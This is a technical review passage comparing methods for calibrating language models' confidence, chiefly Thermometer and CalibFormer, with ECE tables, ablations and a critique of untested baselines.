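The gap between Thermometer's ECE and the oracle's was at least twice as large on the more varied benchmarks, BIG-bench and MRQA, as on MMLU. Thermometer's ECE was higher by 1.6 and 1.7 points for the two models on MMLU, 4.6 and 3.5 points on BIG-bench, and 3.6 points on MRQA. The number of training tasks may explain part of this difference, because there were 56 for MMLU but only 22 for BIG-bench and six for MRQA.

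A task can also be new in a way that unlabelled questions can't reveal, however many there are. As with domain C in the running example, the questions show where the task's features lie but not how often the model answers correctly.

### Transfer to other benchmarks and larger models

Shen and colleagues also trained Thermometer on one benchmark and tested it on the other. Training on BIG-bench improved the calibration of Llama-2-Chat 7B on MMLU, and the reverse also worked. In both directions, Thermometer usually had a lower ECE than a pooled temperature transferred the same way. These results are encouraging because this is the hardest of their tests for multiple-choice questions, but the paper plots individual tasks without giving average ECEs, so it is unclear how much of the gap to the oracle remains.

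They tested transfer between model sizes by computing each task's temperature with the small model and dividing the large model's logits by that temperature. Temperatures from Llama-2-Chat 7B improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B versions on MMLU. Temperatures from FLAN-T5-XL also improved the calibration of FLAN-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) and Flan-UL2 (20 billion).

Training Thermometer on a small model and applying it to a larger one avoids running the large model over all the training tasks. This works only insofar as both models need similar temperatures on the same task, which is plausible for models that share a design and training method. A single pooled temperature from the small model would also exploit that similarity. Shen and colleagues compared the two approaches for the 13B Llama and for Flan-UL2, and Thermometer typically did better. They didn't make this comparison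 for the 70B model, so the result there shows only an improvement over no calibration.

They ran no test between families, such as using temperatures from Llama to calibrate FLAN-T5, so it is unknown whether such transfer works. The network can't be reused unchanged, because the two models' feature vectors have different lengths (4,096 and 2,048 entries) and encode information differently. One could still reuse the temperatures, but two models trained on different data may be overconfident on different tasks.

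### Retests and successors on newer models

Studies that compare calibrators have mostly left out Thermometer, and there appears to be no independent comparison of it with a pooled temperature on models from 2025 or 2026. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 paper on self-improving language models (unrelated to the satellite-image study with the same short title), adapts Thermometer for its calibration step.

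Luo, Wang and colleagues fit a model's temperature so that its predictions match those of its earlier version. They exclude Thermometer from their comparison because it needs labelled data and an extra network. Their method also uses unlabelled questions from the new task to set a temperature, but it needs a second language model instead of labelled training tasks. On MMLU, it lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, from 16.4% to 8.4%, compared with 8.7% for temperatures fitted on each subject's small labelled validation set. These figures aren't comparable with Thermometer's 7.8%, which was measured on a different model, but they show that newer models still need the correction and that there is now a serious alternative to Thermometer.

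The rival method also works on models whose hidden features are private. Luo, Wang and colleagues used the pretrained version of Gemma-3-12B to set a temperature for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on medical questions, and ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. Thermometer could calibrate such a model only by using temperatures from an open model, and this transfer between families is untested. *SupportCal*, the later refinement of the rival method, doesn't include Thermometer among its baselines either.

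*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the nearest successor that works from hidden features, does not use a temperature. It trains one linear layer to map the final features of a post-trained model to those of its pretrained version, which is usually better calibrated. The pretrained model's output layer converts the mapped features into token probabilities, and the confidence in a response is the average probability of its tokens. Training needs both models' features on the same responses but no labels. The method handles free text directly, without a yes-or-no question.

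ECE averaged 41.2% with no calibration and 21.8% with the projected features across four free-form question-answering datasets and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2). Running the pretrained model on each response gave 19.5%, so the projection adds little error. Most of the remaining error comes from the pretrained model's own confidence, which is unreliable on some datasets. Temperature scaling with human labels reached 7.3%. Tan and colleagues mention Thermometer only when discussing the need for labels, so it is unknown whether Thermometer or their method carries over better to a new task.

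*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) considered Thermometer as a baseline but dropped it for two reasons. First, Thermometer relies on the hidden states of a particular language model, so every new model needs its own training run. Second, its use is ambiguous when a label spans several tokens. Thermometer takes the features at the position just before a one-token answer, but a label such as "somewhat negative" has a different feature vector before each token, and the method has no rule for choosing or combining them.

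## Inferring miscalibration from labelled examples in the prompt

Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal introduce a calibrator called CalibFormer in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*. Unlike Thermometer, CalibFormer works across language models without retraining. It relies on in-context learning, where a model learns a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Those examples can also serve as a small validation set, because the model predicts each example's label from the examples before it, and these predictions can be compared with the true labels.

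CalibFormer is a transformer with 0.61 million parameters. Dhar and colleagues trained it on three language models and ten classification tasks, then applied it unchanged to other models and tasks.

### Ten examples as a validation set

In the running example, the model is right 90% of the time in A and 70% in B, so labelled examples in the prompt can help tell the two apart. The simplest way to use them is to fit a temperature on each prompt's examples. The fitted confidence equals the share of those examples the model gets right, which is a noisy estimate of its accuracy when there are only ten. In A, the model gets all ten right 35% of the time, and the fit pushes its confidence to 1.

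A calibrator trained on many tasks can do better because it has information about which accuracies are common. Suppose it has learned that every task resembles either A or B, with equal probability. If the model gets $s$ of the ten examples right, the best confidence is

$$\hat c = 0.9\,P(A \mid s) + 0.7\,P(B \mid s)$$

| Examples right | Confidence from fitted temperature | Confidence from trained calibrator |
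|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Averaged over all possible prompts, per-domain ECE is 5.7% with the trained calibrator, 9.1% with the fitted temperature and 10% with the pooled temperature. With five examples per prompt, the fitted temperature has an ECE of 14.5%, which is worse than the pooled temperature's. With 20 examples, the fitted temperature's ECE falls to 6.6%.

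The trained calibrator does badly on a task unlike A or B. If the model is right only half the time on such a task, it will typically get five out of ten examples right, but the calibrator still gives a confidence of 0.70.

### Five features and a recovered temperature

At position $t$ in the prompt, the language model has $t-1$ labelled examples and predicts the label of the next input. CalibFormer's input at that position is five numbers:

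1. the probability of the model's top label
2. the probability of its second choice
3. whether its previous prediction was right (1) or wrong (0)
4. the probability $g$ that it gave to the previous example's true label
5. the squared error $(1-g)^2$

The first position has no previous example, so the last three features are set to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. There are always five features, whether a task has two labels or 60. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the closest earlier method, which also measures how unexpected the labels in a prompt are but uses one number per class. Dhar and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it didn't carry over between tasks with different numbers of classes.

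The transformer turns the sequence of features into a confidence $\hat c_t$ at each position. With $a_t = 1$ if the language model's prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=6}^{k+1}\bigl[a_t \log \hat c_t + (1-a_t)\log(1-\hat c_t)\bigr]$$

summed over prompts with $k = 20$ examples. The loss starts at the sixth position, after five labelled examples. At earlier positions there is little evidence in the prompt, so the network could lower its loss mainly by memorising how difficult the training tasks are, which wouldn't help on new ones.

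The output at the last position is the calibrated confidence $\hat c$ for the test question. To get probabilities for the other labels, Dhar and colleagues search for the temperature at which the top label's probability equals $\hat c$. In the running example, a predicted confidence of 0.7 gives $T = 2.59$, the temperature that B needs. (The paper multiplies the logits by $T$, so its $T$ is the reciprocal of the one here.) With $K$ options, the top probability is at least $1/K$ at any positive temperature, so no such temperature exactly matches a predicted confidence below $1/K$.

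### Widening the range of miscalibration

The three training models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and the tasks included sentiment, topic and toxicity classification. Dhar and colleagues generated 5,000 sequences for each pair of model and task. They altered some sequences to create other kinds of miscalibration, because the three models were overconfident in similar ways.

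Confidence augmentation divides all the logits in a sequence by a random temperature of at least 1. The temperature's upper limit rises with the sequence's average confidence but never exceeds 2. For two options and a confidence of 0.9, the limit is 1.92, and dividing by it lowers confidence to 0.76. The record of right and wrong answers doesn't change, so a model that was calibrated at 0.9 becomes underconfident.

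Label augmentation keeps the predictions and replaces the true labels with labels drawn from the model's probabilities at some temperature. At a temperature of 1, this makes the model perfectly calibrated, because a label with probability 0.9 is drawn 90% of the time. Higher temperatures make the model wrong more often at the same confidence. In the two-option example, the mild setting uses temperatures from 1 to 1.38 and gives accuracies of 83% to 90%. The severe setting uses temperatures from 2 to 3.5 and gives accuracies of 65% to 75%.

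Together, the augmentations train the network to leave well-calibrated confidences unchanged and to make large corrections when the examples in the prompt show they are needed. But label augmentation can't simulate a model that is wrong more often than chance, because the model's top label is always the most likely one to be drawn.

### Results on unseen tasks and models

The eight test tasks cover tool use (When2Call and MetaTool), toxic or harmful text (Wikitoxic and WildGuard), user intents (MASSIVE), medical exam questions (MedQA), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and counterfactual statements in Amazon reviews. Dhar and colleagues tested all eight on Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and four of them on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is available only through an interface that returns token probabilities. They chose the examples in each prompt at random or by similarity to the test question.

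They compared CalibFormer with four other methods:

- Sequential temperature: a temperature fitted on the model's predictions for the prompt's examples, each made from the examples before it.
- Fixed-size temperature: the same fit, but with each prediction made from a random half of the other examples.
- In-context calibration: a correction that divides out the model's average preference for each label.
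- Permutation averaging: the average prediction over five orderings of the examples.

The table gives average ECE in per cent. The last two methods were tested only on Phi because of their cost and poor results in small trials.

| Model | Examples | No calibration | In-context calibration | Permutation averaging | Sequential temperature | Fixed-size temperature | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
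| Phi-4-mini | Random | 25.7 | 27.8 | 21.4 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Similar | 18.3 | – | 14.1 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Random | 10.2 | – | – | 7.3 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Similar | 8.3 | – | – | 6.6 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Random | 20.9 | – | – | 7.6 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Similar | 18.0 | – | – | 7.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Random | 12.2 | – | – | 8.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
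| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Similar | 10.2 | – | – | 8.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

These figures are smooth ECE, which uses a kernel instead of bins to average the errors at nearby confidences. The procedure sets the kernel's width automatically, so there is no number of bins to choose (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). The figures aren't directly comparable with the binned ECEs of other studies.

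CalibFormer has the lowest average error in every row, but much of the improvement comes from fitted temperatures. For Phi with similar examples, the sequential temperature removes 9.9 points of error and CalibFormer removes another 2.3. Assuming the eight tasks are independent, the 95% interval for that extra gain is roughly 0.4 to 4.3 points, so CalibFormer is probably better, but by an uncertain amount.

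The case for CalibFormer is stronger on Brier score. With random examples, the sequential temperature worsened the average score from 0.308 to 0.321 on Qwen and from 0.246 to 0.261 on Gemini, even though it lowered ECE on both. CalibFormer improved the scores from the same starting points to 0.298 and 0.223. A temperature fitted on a handful of examples varies from prompt to prompt, and the Brier score penalises the resulting errors on individual questions.

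Some test tasks closely resemble tasks used to develop CalibFormer. The training tasks included toxic chat messages, and the validation tasks, which were used to choose the final version of the network, included banking intents. Qwen3.5-9B is also from the same family as one of the training models.

### Too little correction and too much

Of the 48 combinations of open model, task and example selection, CalibFormer had the lowest ECE in 40 and tied in one. The other seven were the four with the highest uncalibrated ECE and the three with the lowest:

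| Model | Task | Examples | No calibration | Better fitted temperature | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | WildGuard | Random | 46.5 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | When2Call | Random | 36.4 | 11.4 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | When2Call | Similar | 33.1 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | MedQA | Random | 28.8 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Amazon reviews | Random | 4.9 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MedQA | Similar | 4.4 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
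| Qwen3.5-9B | Amazon reviews | Similar | 4.3 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

A calibrator that pulls its estimates towards its training tasks should produce this pattern. It probably corrects too little where the model is unusually overconfident and too much where the model is already well calibrated. In the Qwen rows, the fitted temperatures do even more harm.

Dhar and colleagues say that when the uncalibrated model does better, the difference is generally within the standard error. But their appendix reports standard deviations, which are 0.8 and 1.1 points over ten runs for Qwen on Amazon reviews with similar examples. The 2-point difference therefore has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so calibration does do a small amount of harm in this case.

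### How many examples, and which parts matter

More examples in the prompt improved Phi's accuracy but only slightly reduced its uncalibrated ECE. More examples also helped every recalibration method, and CalibFormer had the lowest average ECE at every number of examples tested. Averaged over the three open models, its ECE was 5.4% with 5 to 15 examples and rose only to 6.0% with 3 to 10.

Dhar and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, using 5 to 15 examples:

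| Version | ECE, % |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 18.12 |
| Full CalibFormer | 5.41 |
| Only confidence and correctness as features | 5.47 |
| Half the training tasks | 5.83 |
| No augmentation | 5.72 |
| Input embeddings added | 8.46 |
| Embeddings added, with their entries shuffled in training | 5.70 |
| Network predicts a temperature | 7.50 |
| Logistic regression on prompt averages | 5.74 |
| Isotonic regression | 11.06 |

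The transformer contributes little, since logistic regression on seven numbers (the top two probabilities for the test question and the prompt averages of five similar features) achieves 97% of the improvement. Most of the benefit therefore comes from learning, over many tasks, how to combine a model's confidence with its recent record.

Embeddings made transfer much worse because the network could memorise which training task an input came from. Shuffling the embedding entries differently for each training sequence prevented this, because the network could then use only the similarities between inputs in the same prompt. Methods that predict temperatures from features could also memorise their training tasks.

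Predicting a temperature worked less well than predicting confidence directly, which Dhar and colleagues attribute to direct prediction being more stable and transferable. A more specific reason may be that CalibFormer's features don't contain enough information to choose the temperature. Suppose the top two labels have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. If one other label has the remaining 0.2, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability to 0.46. If 58 other labels share the remaining 0.2 equally, the same temperature lowers it to 0.17. CalibFormer's features are identical in both cases. Predicting confidence avoids the problem because the later search uses all the logits.

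The difference is much smaller by Brier score, at 0.384 for the version that predicts a temperature and 0.381 for the full method, compared with 0.432 without calibration.

### Reading the coverage plot

To check whether new tasks resemble the training data, Dhar and colleagues described each pair of model and task by its average confidence and accuracy at each of 21 positions in the prompt. They then plotted these 42 numbers in two dimensions using UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. In the plot for Phi, training data from three models and ten tasks covered the unseen tasks much better than data from two models and five tasks. They take this as evidence that the features capture kinds of miscalibration that recur across tasks.

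The plot is weak evidence because UMAP can distort distances. *ClusterGraph* (2024) gives an example in which an apparent outlier in a UMAP plot was not an outlier in the original data, and a cluster near the centre was actually far away. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025), UMAP produced nearly the same clusters for real cell data and for an artificial dataset whose points were almost equally far apart. A new task can therefore appear among the training tasks without being close to them. Measuring its distance to the nearest training task in all 42 dimensions would be a better test.

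Averages can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on every kind of question. If its confidence is always 0.8, its ECE is 0. If its confidence is 1.0 on half the questions and 0.6 on the rest, its ECE is 0.20. Both cases have the same position in the plot because the average confidence is 0.8 in each. Three of the four cases where CalibFormer lost to a fitted temperature on a badly calibrated task involve Phi, the model in the plot.

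Experiments on simpler problems suggest what could happen outside the training range. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small transformers to infer linear functions from examples. Each function corresponded to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training functions all lay within a set angle of one fixed direction. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well on new functions inside the range but poorly outside it. When it was larger, they did well in every direction, including those missing from training. With few examples, the narrowly trained transformers beat ordinary least squares inside their range, much as the calibrator restricted to A or B beats a fitted temperature.

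Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* that the kind of variety in the training data also matters. A transformer trained only on separate sine and cosine functions failed on most sums of these functions. Adding one kind of sum to its training data lowered the average squared error on sums from 0.067 to 0.004 with 11 to 20 examples in the prompt.

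CalibFormer may therefore work well on a new task if the miscalibration there combines patterns seen in training, and fail if the pattern is new, for example if the model being calibrated is most confident when it is wrong. The labels in the prompt would contain some evidence of the new pattern, but the network may not have learned to use it.

### Baselines that the comparison leaves out

CalibFormer's weights don't depend on the new task, but its predictions use that task's labels, which makes its problem easier than Thermometer's. This requires no extra labelling if the user has already put the labels in the prompt.

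However, the experiments required many more labels than any one prompt contains. Dhar and colleagues drew the examples for each test question from the task's whole training set, and choosing similar examples is only useful with a large labelled pool. Anyone with such a pool could fit one temperature on hundreds of examples, but the study doesn't test this; it fits temperatures using only the examples in a single prompt.

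It also does not test a single temperature fitted on the pooled data from the ten training tasks. This baseline needs no labels from the new task, and in the running example it did almost as well as a temperature fitted on ten examples.

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, did compare the two kinds of temperature. They tested PaLM2-Large and LLaMA-65B, both from 2023, on random mixtures of domains. The domains were MMLU's subjects and, in XNLI, combinations of genre and language for judging whether one sentence follows from another. ECE was, in per cent:

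| Model and benchmark | No calibration | Pooled temperature | Temperature from 20 labelled examples | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI | 5.9 | 5.7 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| PaLM2-Large, MMLU | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 10.9 | 9.9 | 12.0 | 7.4 |

The temperature fitted on 20 examples did worse than both the pooled temperature and no calibration in every row of the table. The paper's own method uses a fine-tuned language model to predict, from 20 unlabelled questions, how accuracy varies with confidence.

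The comparison favours the pooled temperature because the test mixtures contained only domains that had also supplied its fitting data, and because Li and colleagues chose the 20-example temperature by its ECE on those 20 examples, which is a noisier criterion than NLL. Even so, the result suggests that a pooled temperature could be a stronger baseline than a prompt-fitted one for models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemini, which were only moderately miscalibrated initially. CalibFormer's lead over the pooled temperature has not been measured.
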